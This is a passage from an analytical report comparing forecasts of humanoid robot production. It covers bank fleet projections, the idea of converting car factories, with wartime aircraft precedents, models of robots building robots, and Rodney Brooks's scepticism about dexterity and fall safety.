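The bank's forecast for 2030 has changed even more. In February 2025 it expected China's humanoid market to be worth 12 billion yuan (1.64 billion dollars) in 2030, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley’s ‘Humanoid 100’ list* (2025). By June 2026 it expected 15 billion dollars, nine times as much.

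Morgan Stanley's forecast for China's fleet in 2050 was 302.3 million robots in May 2025 and the same a year later, as CnTechPost reported in *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). Over that year the bank raised its forecast of world revenue in 2050 from $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion without adding any robots, so it must have assumed higher prices or counted more kinds of income. The 2050 fleet forecast seems to be based on estimates of which jobs robots could do, and one surprisingly good year in China gives little reason to change those estimates.

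Goldman made its largest revision before many robots had been sold. Between early 2023 and January 2024, it raised its estimate of the 2035 market from $6 billion to $38 billion. Du and Isayama wrote that progress in AI had surprised them most, citing Google's robot models and Tesla's videos of Optimus, and that components had become about 40 percent cheaper. The forecast for shipments rose only about fourfold, so the revenue they expected from each robot must have risen too, which is odd when parts were getting cheaper. Their pessimistic case changed from a market that might disappear by 2028 to a two-year delay in mass production of the most capable models.

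Forecasts for the United States have also risen. In 2024, Jonas estimated that the country would have a total of 40,000 robots by 2030. JPMorgan now expects American factories to build at least seven times that many in 2030 alone.

### If adoption comes late, or stops early

An S-shaped curve, which climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling, fits Morgan Stanley's fleet figures well:

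fleet in year t = 1,092 million ÷ (1 + e^(−0.46 × (t − 2044.3)))

The curve has a ceiling of 1,092 million robots and a steepness of 0.46, and the fleet reaches half the ceiling in early 2044. It gives 15 million robots for 2035, close to the bank's published figure of 13 million. A delay makes the whole curve later, and a lower ceiling scales it down.

| Change to the forecast | Fleet in 2050 |
|---|---|
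| None | 1.02 billion |
| Adoption five years earlier | 1.08 billion |
| Adoption five years later | About 630 million |
| Ceiling halves | About 510 million |
| Five years later, and ceiling halves | About 320 million |
| Adoption ten years later | About 134 million |

The five-year result depends on the shape of the growth curve. If the fleet instead grew at a constant rate between 2040 and 2050, a five-year delay would leave about 370 million robots in 2050. The ten-year result does not depend on the curve because it is Morgan Stanley's own figure for 2040.

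An early start adds only about 6 percent to the 2050 fleet, because the fleet is already close to its ceiling by then. Recent sales have beaten the bank's forecasts, which is decent evidence against a long delay but little evidence of how high the ceiling is. If humanoids can do only half as many jobs as the analysts supposed, a fast start won't make up the difference.

### Assumptions without data, and forecasters with an interest

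Sparenblek and colleagues could look up the number of workers in each occupation and their pay, which are both well measured. The share of those workers that robots will replace is a judgement, and no occupation yet has a record of humanoids replacing even 5 percent of its workers. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 930 million working robots would equal nearly one for every four people in the world's labour force of four billion.

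The adoption curve has almost as little evidence behind it. Bank of America's analysts cited a Counterpoint Research projection that warehouses, car plants and other factories would account for 72 percent of humanoid installations by 2027. Entertainment, research and data collection still took most shipments in the first half of 2026, so the mix of buyers would have to change very quickly. Bank of America expects this change because it thinks ageing workforces, labour shortages and high staff turnover will make robots attractive even before they match people. Workforces are ageing, and the trend is easy to forecast, but a shortage of workers doesn't show that robots will be able to do the work.

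Goldman's five-year service life is also an assumption. Sparenblek and colleagues give five to eight years as the industry's target, and Roland Berger found that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use. If robots wore out sooner, manufacturers would have to build more of them each year to maintain a fleet of a given size, and each robot would be a worse purchase.

Some price data exist, at least for small machines. CnTechPost reported that Unitree's average selling price has dropped to about 25,000 dollars, already half the starting price Morgan Stanley assumed for poorer countries. Large industrial robots still cost much more. Jonas warned of "false precision" when asked to describe an economy with a billion humanoids.

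The forecasters also have commercial interests in the industry. Goldman Sachs and William Blair both disclose that they do or seek business with the companies they write about. Alongside its June forecast, Morgan Stanley raised its target share price for a favoured stock by more than 70 percent. China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026) identifies the stock as the gear maker Leaderdrive. A year earlier, the Morgan Stanley analyst Sheng Zhong had told listeners that it was "not too early to invest in this mega trend". Roland Berger advises manufacturers on strategy, and its study includes a chapter on how they should position themselves in the new industry.

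These interests favour big numbers, but they don't explain Morgan Stanley's recent mistakes, because those forecasts were too low. The bank has also warned its clients about doubtful orders and, after a visit to Shenzhen in 2026, about the risk of overcapacity in the industry. An analyst who is badly wrong about this year's shipments hears about it within months, but nobody can check the forecasts for 2050 for another 24 years.

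## The conversion view: car factories could switch to robots within a few years

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), the writer Benjamin Todd argued that if robots became good enough to do people's physical work, the world's existing car plants could switch to making them and might be producing about a billion a year in under five years. That is roughly a hundred times the long-term target for Tesla's Texas site.

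### Todd's estimate

The calculation treats the weight of cars built each year as a measure of industrial capacity:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg per robot = about 844 million robots a year

Todd rounds the answer up to a billion. The 50 percent is "conversion efficiency", the share of car-making capacity that would remain after factories switched to robots. It is a guess, and Todd asked readers who knew about manufacturing to improve on it. The five years come from a comparison with the Second World War, when American car companies began making planes and tanks "in a matter of years".

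Todd's estimate assumes that robots can truly substitute for human workers at a small fraction of the cost, so that customers would want a billion a year. Clumsy robots would sell in smaller numbers, and safety rules or a public backlash could limit sales of even good ones. The five years therefore start when robots become capable enough, and Todd did not say when that would be.

If car factories aren't converted, Todd expects much slower growth. Tesla more than doubled its car output in many of its early years. At one doubling a year, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take about 17 years. Starting from the roughly 50,000 that Counterpoint Research projects for 2026 would shorten that by only a little over two years. At 30 percent growth a year, which Todd says many large companies have sustained, going from 10,000 to a billion would take 44 years.

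### Are kilograms the right measure?

Weight works well enough for comparing similar products. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, treats airframe weight as a better index of wartime output than the number of planes, since a heavy bomber took far more work than a trainer. Cars and robots are less alike, so weight is a weaker basis for comparing them. Most of a car's weight is steel, much of it in body panels that a press can stamp in seconds. A robot has much less metal and many more joints, and the parts that are hard to make are small, such as precision gears and hands. Each finished robot also needs calibration so that its software can track the exact position of its limbs.

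Todd's figures imply that about nine robots would replace each car. According to Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, a humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gear sets that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. Suppliers would therefore have to deliver roughly 190 to 375 reducers for every car the industry stopped making.

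Estimating output by floor space instead of weight gives a much lower figure. Car factories build about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year. For robots, Denain and Rivière took the target for Agility's RoboFab, cut it by 40 percent to be cautious, and got about 0.09 humanoids per square foot, so a converted plant would build roughly as many robots as it used to build cars. If the whole industry converted, it would make about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure.

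The floor-space estimate is shaky too, because RoboFab currently builds only 150 to 500 robots a year, far below even the reduced target. A mature line might also produce more robots in the same space than Agility planned for. But the estimate does at least compare one assembly plant with another. An output of 80 million a year would still be enormous, enough to maintain a fleet of 400 million robots if each lasted five years.

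### The replies

Todd also posted the estimate on the forum LessWrong, as *Once robots can do physical jobs*, and readers raised several objections. One said people would still want cars, and Todd answered that converting half the factories would still give half a billion robots a year. Another argued that a kilogram of robot needs perhaps twice as much processing as a kilogram of car, and Todd accepted a factor of two. Together the two corrections reduce the estimate to about 210 million. Todd considered such changes minor because he meant the calculation to be right only to the nearest power of ten.

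With batteries the size of Figure 03's, a billion robots a year would need 2.3 billion kilowatt-hours of battery capacity, slightly more than the 2 billion that Denain and Rivière give for the world's current annual output. Todd had also seen a suggestion that this many robots would need ten times the world's current lithium production, but that looks too high.

A commenter on Todd's site made a more damaging objection, that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Large car plants depend on several layers of suppliers spread across whole regions, and a shortage of one part can stop the line. The commenter thought these robots were more like surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which people still build largely by hand, and expected the move from laboratory to factory to take 20 years. The point about suppliers holds up much better than this comparison, which now seems too pessimistic.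 The commenter assumed a body with 240 degrees of freedom, over three times as many as XPeng's IRON has, and AgiBot has since built 10,000 robots in six months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, asked Todd to "zoom in" on the conversion step. Kokotajlo's own "wild guess" was that a wartime effort could multiply robot output by about ten each year for a couple of years. He estimated that going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take five years, or about one with superintelligent AI. He also defended the comparison with cars, writing that both products use batteries, chips, electric motors and sensors, that neither needs a clean room, and that robots don't need the giant casting presses Tesla uses for car bodies. He had in mind a basic robot that might wear out after a year, so making a billion a year might sustain a fleet of only a billion.

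Denain and Rivière's report comes nearest to the detailed analysis Kokotajlo wanted, and it supports his view on most components. The world already makes far more cameras, bearings and wiring than robots would need. Reducers are the main exception. If every suitable reducer went into a humanoid, current output would supply about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase that number 10 to 30 times by 2030, to between 5 and 15 million, which is still far below any version of Todd's estimate.

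### How fast American aircraft output grew

Todd and Kokotajlo both rely on the example of the Second World War, for which detailed records exist. The table uses official figures from *The Production Record*.

| Year | US military aircraft | Multiple of previous year | Heavy bombers | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | | | |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 2.8 | 61 | |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 313 | 5.1 |
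| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 2,576 | 8.2 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 9,485 | 3.7 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 16,045 | 1.7 |

Output of all military aircraft rose 45-fold in five years. Tenfold growth each year would have multiplied it by 100,000. Heavy bomber output grew at close to Kokotajlo's rate in 1942, but only for one year and from a very small base. Part of the slowdown in 1944 was deliberate, because the government had begun to cut its orders. Todd conceded in the replies that wartime industry had not sustained tenfold annual growth for five years.

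If humanoid output grew from 50,000 in 2026 as fast as heavy bomber output did from 1940 to 1944, it would reach about 13 million in 2030. If it grew at the slower rate of all military aircraft output, it would reach a little over two million in 2031. Denain and Rivière considered a surge in demand at the end of 2027 and judged a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

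### What the car companies converted

*Expansion of Aircraft Production*, the preceding chapter of the official history, attributes most of the increase in aircraft output to plants and extensions built after 1939. The government paid for 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants from 1940 to 1945.

Car companies were reluctant to give up their own lines. They claimed that only 10 to 15 percent of their machine tools could make munitions, while union leaders and the machine-tool industry said 50 percent. No company would convert a working plant and lose customers unless its competitors did the same, so in 1940 and 1941 the government mostly gave them new factories. It halted production of passenger cars after 31 January 1942, and by June the industry was using about 66 percent of its machine tools for war work. The companies had greatly understated what was possible, which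 is good evidence for Todd, but it took a government order to make them convert on this scale. Todd expects early profit margins of 90 to 99 percent on robots to provide the incentive instead.

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan is the most famous case, although Ford built it from scratch. Workers broke ground on 18 April 1941, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* reports that the first B-24 bombers came out in September 1942 and that Ford completed only 56 by the end of that year. In September 1943, army officials seriously proposed taking over the plant's management.

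The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* attributes much of the delay to the government's constant design changes, each of which required expensive work on a line laid out for a fixed design. In April 1944, three years after groundbreaking, the plant reached a rate of one bomber every 63 minutes and built 453 that month. The official history instead gives a monthly peak of 428, in August. Both figures are well above the 350 complete planes and kits a month planned in 1941, but the army soon cut its orders because it wanted the newer B-29.

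General Motors did convert existing plants. In January 1942 it formed a division called Eastern Aircraft from five East Coast plants that had made cars, batteries and hardware, according to *From Building Buicks to Bombers During WWII*. The division's first fighter flew about seven months later. Eastern built 13,449 aircraft during the war, nearly twice as many as Ford, though they were much smaller. The aircraft maker Grumman had already designed and started producing both models that Eastern built. A converted plant would face something closer to Ford's problem if a robot maker redesigned its robots' hands every year.

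Eastern and Ford together assembled only about 7 percent of American military aircraft, but car companies built over half of the aircraft engines made during the war. Engines were the aircraft parts most similar to what car companies already made, yet converting a car-engine factory to full production of aircraft engines took about 23 months, the same as building a new engine plant. Most of that time went into making the special machinery, which took just as long with an existing building. New aircraft assembly plants took 31 months on average.

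Machine tools were scarce across the industry until the end of 1942. Managers were also scarce, as the five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later. Humanoid makers have about as little experience at that scale as the aircraft companies had, which is an argument for letting carmakers run the factories even if much of the equipment has to be new.

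Modern conversions can be faster when the product changes less. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car-assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months, and they cite Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which needed 8 to 10 months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles. Tesla's first Optimus line, in former car-making space at Fremont, will be a closer test of converting a car factory to robots, because Louisville still makes cars. Urgency alone doesn't guarantee speed, either. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American and European output of artillery shells grew by only about 1.7 times a year.

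### What would carry over to robots

A converted car factory would keep its building, power supply, loading bays and much of its workforce. Space is unlikely to limit production. Denain and Rivière calculate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, which by their figure for car plants is about an eighth of the space the world's carmakers use. Conversion would save the most time in Western countries, where a new factory usually takes two years or more. In China, which makes nearly all of today's humanoids, a new factory can take as little as six to nine months, so converting an old one offers little advantage.

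Body presses, welding lines and paint shops would mostly be useless for making robots. They are among the largest equipment in a car plant, and they handle much of the weight that Todd counts as capacity.

Some suppliers could switch more easily than others. Companies that make wiring, cameras, batteries, bearings and cast or moulded parts could serve robot makers with modest changes, and AgiBot already buys from the car industry's supply chain. Electric motors are harder, because the precise servo motors in robot joints could run short if production reached a few million robots a year. Gearbox makers know how to cut and harden gears, but robot reducers need finer tolerances and different machines. Judging by the wartime engine plants, which are probably the best guide, gearbox makers would need about two years from the decision to reach full output. A carmaker could clear and refit an assembly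 hall in less than half that time, so it would need to order the gear-cutting machines long before it stopped making cars.

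## The self-expansion view: robots that build robots

Converting car factories could raise robot output only as far as existing buildings and machine tools allow. The self-expansion view concerns growth beyond that point. If robots could do all the work of making robots, including mining ore, cutting gears and building factories and power stations, a larger fleet could build more of everything, and a shortage of human workers would no longer limit output. Output would then grow exponentially, by a similar percentage each year, for as long as materials and energy lasted.

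How soon robots that build robots would produce a large fleet depends mostly on how long the fleet takes to double. Growing from 50,000 robots to about 800 million requires 14 doublings, which would take 70 years if the fleet doubled every five years, or 14 years if it doubled every year.

### Where the idea comes from

In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann described an economy as a list of production processes, each of which turns some goods into others. A steel mill, for example, uses ore and electricity, wears out its furnaces a little and produces steel. Von Neumann worked out how to compute the maximum rate at which all the goods can grow together if people put every output back into production. Goods that are slow to reproduce hold that rate down, because extra steel is useless without machines to shape it.

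After the Second World War, John von Neumann turned to machines that copy themselves. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his thought experiment, in which a machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks out the parts listed on its instruction tape, joins them into a second machine and copies the tape. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the machine is supplied with fairly advanced parts and doesn't have to make them.

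Their book records a ten-week NASA summer study in 1980. One of its teams designed a factory for the Moon that would mine lunar soil, make its own parts and build copies of itself, starting from a "seed" of 100 tons. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team chose that weight partly because NASA could plausibly launch it. The seed was to reproduce itself in one year. Much of the design work concerned closure, the team's term for whether a factory can supply itself with every material, part and assembly method it needs. The team proposed developing the factory on Earth in four stages. A robot arm would first assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, then make other products too, then start from metal bars and sheets, and finally from ore.

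The researcher Carl Shulman applied the idea to AI in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He began with a world in which AI is better than people at mental work but robots are still scarce. At first people would do physical work for the AI, taking instructions through phones and headsets. They would convert car plants to build robots, and in less than a year the robots could do more physical work than the whole human workforce. After that, Shulman thought, the robot industry could double in months.

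Shulman's argument for a doubling time of under a year depends on two round-number guesses. The first is that doubling everything in one year would make capital about ten times as expensive, because a company would have to recover most of a factory's cost in that year instead of spreading it over the usual ten or so. The second is that mass production, better designs and the disappearance of wages would make robots about ten times cheaper, which would cancel out the higher cost of capital.

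*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, divides the process into stages. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later Forethought podcast with Davidson, lists them as human labour directed by AI, autonomous replicators, and atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom). The podcast also makes a case for doubling times as short as a week. Nobody has built the technology for the last stage, so only the first two relate closely to the kind of robots now on sale.

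The most detailed estimates are by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Binder's series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), applies von Neumann's growth model to US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Its main result is a doubling time of about a year once robots and AI can do every job, close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research.

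### The labour limit

A robot's price gives a rough idea of how much human work goes into making it, because most of the price ends up as wages for people from miners to assemblers. Binder assumes a mass-produced robot costs 30,000 dollars. If all of that paid wages of 30 dollars an hour, the robot would take 1,000 hours of work to make. The true figure at those wages would be lower, since some of the money goes to the owners of land and machines, but at 10 dollars an hour the same price could pay for 3,000 hours.

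Suppose the robot works as fast as a person for 7,000 hours a year, or about 19 hours a day, which Figure 03's charging time would allow.

7,000 hours worked ÷ 1,000 hours per robot = 7 robots a year

Each robot could do the work of making seven more in a year, and the new ones could start work as soon as they were finished. With this kind of continuous growth, the doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the yearly growth rate:

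0.69 ÷ 7 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

Slower and more expensive robots would take much longer. The last column of the table assumes that a fifth of the fleet wears out each year.

| Price | Speed compared with a person | Robots' worth of work done in a year | Doubling time, no wear | Doubling time, with wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Same | 7 | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| $100,000 | Half | 1.05 | 8 months | 10 months |
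| $300,000 | Half | 0.35 | 2 years | 4.6 years |

If the $300,000 robot lasted only two years, it would wear out before it had done enough work to replace itself, and the fleet would shrink.

Only a small part of this work happens in the robot factory. Denain and Rivière report that Agility planned to employ 500 people at a plant making 10,000 robots a year, which is 100 hours per robot if each person works 2,000 hours a year. They estimate that an industry making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, or 8 to 24 hours per robot. Even if humanoids took over every job on the final assembly line, they would replace at most about a tenth of the 1,000 hours. Workers at suppliers, mines, power stations and transport companies do the rest.

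Given these figures, a lack of workers is also unlikely to limit production of the first several million robots a year. Carmakers could staff those factories with people. Robots that build robots would matter more for a fleet of hundreds of millions, because suppliers and construction companies would then be competing for workers too.

### The capital limit

A gear factory with a thousand extra robots still cannot cut more gears than its machines allow. The capital limit is the time an economy needs to duplicate its machines and buildings:

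years to duplicate = value of machines and buildings ÷ yearly output reinvested

The United States has very roughly $2.50 of machines, buildings and other structures for every dollar of yearly output. If it reinvested all its output and nothing wore out, it would need 2.5 years to duplicate this stock at today's rate of output. New equipment would add to output, which shortens the doubling time to 0.69 × 2.5, or about 1.7 years. The next table assumes that 5 percent of the stock wears out each year.

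| Share of output reinvested | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35% | 2 years |
| Half | 15% | 4.6 years |
| One fifth | 3% | 23 years |

The bottom row is close to the present. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, puts consumption at about four-fifths of output, and growth of 3 percent is close to the actual US rate. Binder explains that reinvestment is low because extra factories would have no workers. Robots could staff those factories, which would give companies a reason to reinvest more, as in the higher rows.

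Binder's estimate is closer to one year than two because a robot economy would not need to copy things like houses, shops and offices, which account for a lot of capital but contribute little to making more machines. Binder finds that in the fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery's share of output would be 16 times what it is now, and metal production's share would be 11 times.

For a robot that costs 30,000 dollars, the labour limit is five weeks and the capital limit is one to two years. The capital limit governs because robots without equipment would stand idle. Binder's results show the same thing. With factories running their present hours, the economy takes 1.1 years to double even if robots and computers are free, compared with 1.2 years at their expected cost.

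Binder wrote in the essay that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference. That seems too strong, since such a rise lengthens the doubling time in the series to 2.1 years. Labour could still become the tighter limit if robots stayed as slow and expensive as the worst one in the first table.

### Delays, mines and wear

Binder adds complications one at a time. The table converts the resulting growth rates into doubling times in years.

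| Assumptions, each added to those above | Factories run present hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment takes one month to become productive, buildings six | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. A half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy races ahead, so waiting two years is expensive if output could have doubled twice in that time. Binder's third post uses a simple model of an economy in which all new capital takes equally long to come into use:

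growth = growth without delay × e^(−growth × delay)

An economy that could double in 0.9 years without delays would take about 1.2 years to double with a six-month delay, 1.9 years with a two-year delay and 2.9 years with a five-year delay. Even if better machines cut the doubling time without delays to four months, a two-year delay would raise it to about 14 months.

Mines are a particular problem because they take so long to open. If the economy doubled every year and a mine took seven years to open, its developers would have to plan for an economy 128 times larger than the one they started in. Von Neumann's model doesn't have this problem because it describes steady growth that is already under way, with every mine begun in time, but at the start of a robot boom developers would not yet have begun the mines they needed.

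Binder deals with part of this problem in a separate model of the change from today's economy. In it, electricity output takes about four years to double the first time and another two to double again, while robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. That would be far more than the 1.5 to 3 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030. However, Binder counts these years from the point when AI can do human work in general. He doesn't say when that will be, but mentions 2030 and 2050 as possibilities.

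Ordinary wear on factory equipment makes little difference to growth. If machines wore out in proportion to use rather than with age, growth with factories running day and night would be about 2.5 percentage points lower than the original 85%. Wear on the robots, especially their short-lived hands, could matter more, since a robot that needs replacing five times as often costs the economy roughly five times as much.

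### Could it be much faster?

Binder later estimated that each doubling would take four to eight months using only methods that exist now or have existed. An economy without human workers needs no offices or canteens. In such an economy, a cheap machine that soon wears out is also a better investment than one that lasts 30 years, because within a few years either would be a tiny part of the total.

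Returning to older, more labour-intensive production methods could also speed up growth. Since 1947 American companies have replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed for each unit of output. Binder calculates that the growth rate the US economy could reach with free labour has more than halved over that time. A steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment might suit a robot economy better than a modern mill with five workers. Binder calls these effects "a grab bag", each with its own uncertainties, and some of the calculations extrapolate from small changes in wages to a collapse in the cost of labour.

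Shulman compares industry with living things. Some cyanobacteria, which run on sunlight, can double in a day, and fruit flies can have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), the interviewer Rob Wiblin objected that larger, more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, and that human populations grow by about 4 percent a year at best. Shulman replied that wild animals are short of food and children need years of learning, whereas farm chickens with unlimited food grow enormous in six weeks and an AI can immediately copy what it has learned into a new robot. This answers the point about humans well, but an industrial economy also has to make thousands of different parts in different places, and a chicken's growth is poor evidence of how long that takes.

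### Could it take many years?

Advanced chips may be the slowest input to scale up. Readers of Binder's first post on LessWrong argued that chip factories take so long to build, and depend on such specialised equipment, that more money might not speed up construction enough. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by growing larger, but had not studied the question in detail. Even if chips are a small share of the total cost, a shortage could still limit production if every robot needs one. Robots could use older kinds of chip, which are easier to make, although the AI that directs them may need the newest.

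Energy is another slow input. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and finds that switching to solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 years to 1.5 years, not counting any construction delays.

Some tasks may also stay with people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that such "weak links" restrain explosive growth, because output depends on the tasks that improve most slowly. Binder replies that workers who lose their other tasks can move to the ones that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That is a little over four doublings of the whole economy, enough for any robot fleet the banks forecast. If people still had to do half the tasks, though, production could only double. Binder's argument also assumes that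 displaced workers, such as machinists, can do whatever jobs remain.

Regulation could slow growth. Shulman thinks that some government, such as the United Arab Emirates, would always be willing to host the factories. Binder adds that a country that refused would soon fall behind its rivals, and expects roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation, according to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* (2026), a summary of an interview. These are good arguments that a worldwide ban would be hard to maintain, but weaker arguments that growth would be fast. A host country would need nearly complete closure, in the NASA team's sense, or it would have to import machines from countries where regulation slows production. Binder's four-to-eight-month estimate assumes that AI eliminates the time spent on permits.

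The last doubt is whether anyone would reinvest so much. One reader on LessWrong asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Another replied that factories can sell to other factories, and that countries might build factories in an arms race even if consumers wanted nothing more. Binder calculates that if two countries started out equal and one reinvested all its output while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output after two years. Such competition could push reinvestment well above today's one-fifth of output. But Binder estimates that even an economy that reinvests half its output would double only every 20 months, and voters may well want to use more than half for things like new houses and shorter working weeks.

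Shulman told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that such a transformation was more likely than not to have clearly begun within 20 years. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's full interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but very little about how likely it was. That seems fair, since the growth model assumes full automation and so its results can't be evidence that full automation is coming.

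### Robots at work on robot lines

UBTech's factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, started production on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026) gives its planned capacity as more than 10,000 humanoids a year, which, if reached, would meet the goal UBTech had set for the end of 2026. The line finishes a robot every ten minutes.

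10,000 robots × 10 minutes = 100,000 minutes, or about 1,700 hours

That is less than a year of single eight-hour shifts. At the same pace, the line could build more than 50,000 robots a year running day and night, and could have built all 921 full-size robots that UBTech sold in the first half of 2026 in about four working weeks. Parts, orders or testing will probably limit the plant long before line speed does, so robots working through the night would add little to its output at present.

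UBTech's own Cruzr robots already work there beside people, taking goods off stacks, loading pallets and carrying materials. The line also uses collaborative arms (industrial arms that are safe to use near people), other manipulators and automated vehicles. Gasgoo lists no assembly jobs for the humanoids, so UBTech has not yet reached the first stage of the NASA team's plan, in which a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts.

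Other makers have mostly announced plans. When Figure introduced its BotQ factory in 2025, it planned to use its own humanoids on the production line. Apptronik and Jabil had a similar plan for Apollo, beginning with simple jobs such as sorting and delivering parts. Starting with these jobs is sensible because mistakes do less damage there than in assembly, but they are only a small part of the work of building a robot.

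A better measure of progress would cover the whole supply chain. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes one, the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, added up across every stage of production. If robots were taking over their own production, that share would approach 100 percent in the industries that make them.

Ordinary automation has not come close to causing this kind of growth. Denain and Rivière note that industrial arms already help make other robots, but find that the output of arms takes about eight years to double. People still design the products, build the factories and make most of the parts, and customers buy only as many arms as they have work for.

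## The sceptics' view: the robots made in large numbers will not be humanoid

Makers and banks mostly expect mass-produced robots to walk and have human-like hands. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who started building humanoids in 1992, expects robots to be made in large numbers, but in other shapes. His companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to believe that humanoids could take over people's manual jobs within decades.

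Brooks also has a commercial interest. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and some investors have asked him why it should expand when humanoids will soon take over the work.

### Touch and dexterity

The main reason to build a robot in human form is that it could take over existing jobs without anyone rearranging the workplace. Brooks argues that it would need hands about as good as a person's to do this, and human hands depend on touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment at Umeå University, a woman took seven seconds to pick up a match and light it, and four times as long when her fingertips were anaesthetised.

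Robot makers hope that a neural network can learn dexterity from large amounts of data, as other networks learned language. Brooks replies that engineers processed the raw signals before the earlier networks learned from them. Speech recognition learns from sound split into frequency bands, and language models work on word fragments. Both build on older technologies for recording speech and language, and people have never had a comparable way to record touch and play it back. He wrote that Figure and Tesla were relying on videos of people's hands, which don't show the forces involved.

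One reader objected that language models had become fluent without experiencing the things that words refer to, so a robot might become dexterous from sight alone. The objection is fair, but the same reader pointed out that nobody has an internet's worth of data on dexterity. Some hardware has also improved. Figure 03 has sensitive fingertips, and AgiBot's flagship hand senses touch over its whole surface, according to AAP's *AGIBOT Unveils New Generation of Embodied AI Robots and Models*. Although good sensors make it possible to collect the missing data, people still have to do so.

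Brooks thought the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's remark in March 2025 that the problem was only a few years from being solved. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks forecast that the hands on working robots would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He had earlier predicted, and repeated in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, that dexterous hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040.

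He forecasts that over the next fifteen years robots will get wheels instead of feet, then one, two or three arms, often with simple grippers or suction cups. He expects people to keep calling them humanoids, so a sales forecast for humanoids could come true even if the machines sold look nothing like the ones in today's videos.

### Falls, and safety standards for robots that balance

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot because of the danger if it falls. Half-size models seem safe enough to stand beside, but doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy. Brooks says the energy also rises eightfold, but in a simple fall it rises 16-fold, because the larger robot also drops twice as far. The motors that keep a biped upright add to the danger. They put a lot of energy into the legs to recover balance, and if the robot falls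 anyway, the legs can swing hard into anything nearby.

Manufacturers of fixed industrial arms can follow a published safety standard, summarised in ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, but makers of balancing robots have no equivalent. According to a proposal published by MTA, the industrial-arm standard does not cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance, and the standard for service robots excludes industrial sites.

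A working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began writing the missing safety standard in July 2025. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a parts supplier that belongs to the group, gives a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. According to ISO, the text was still a committee draft in June 2026. It covers robots on legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, not in homes. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into a workplace.

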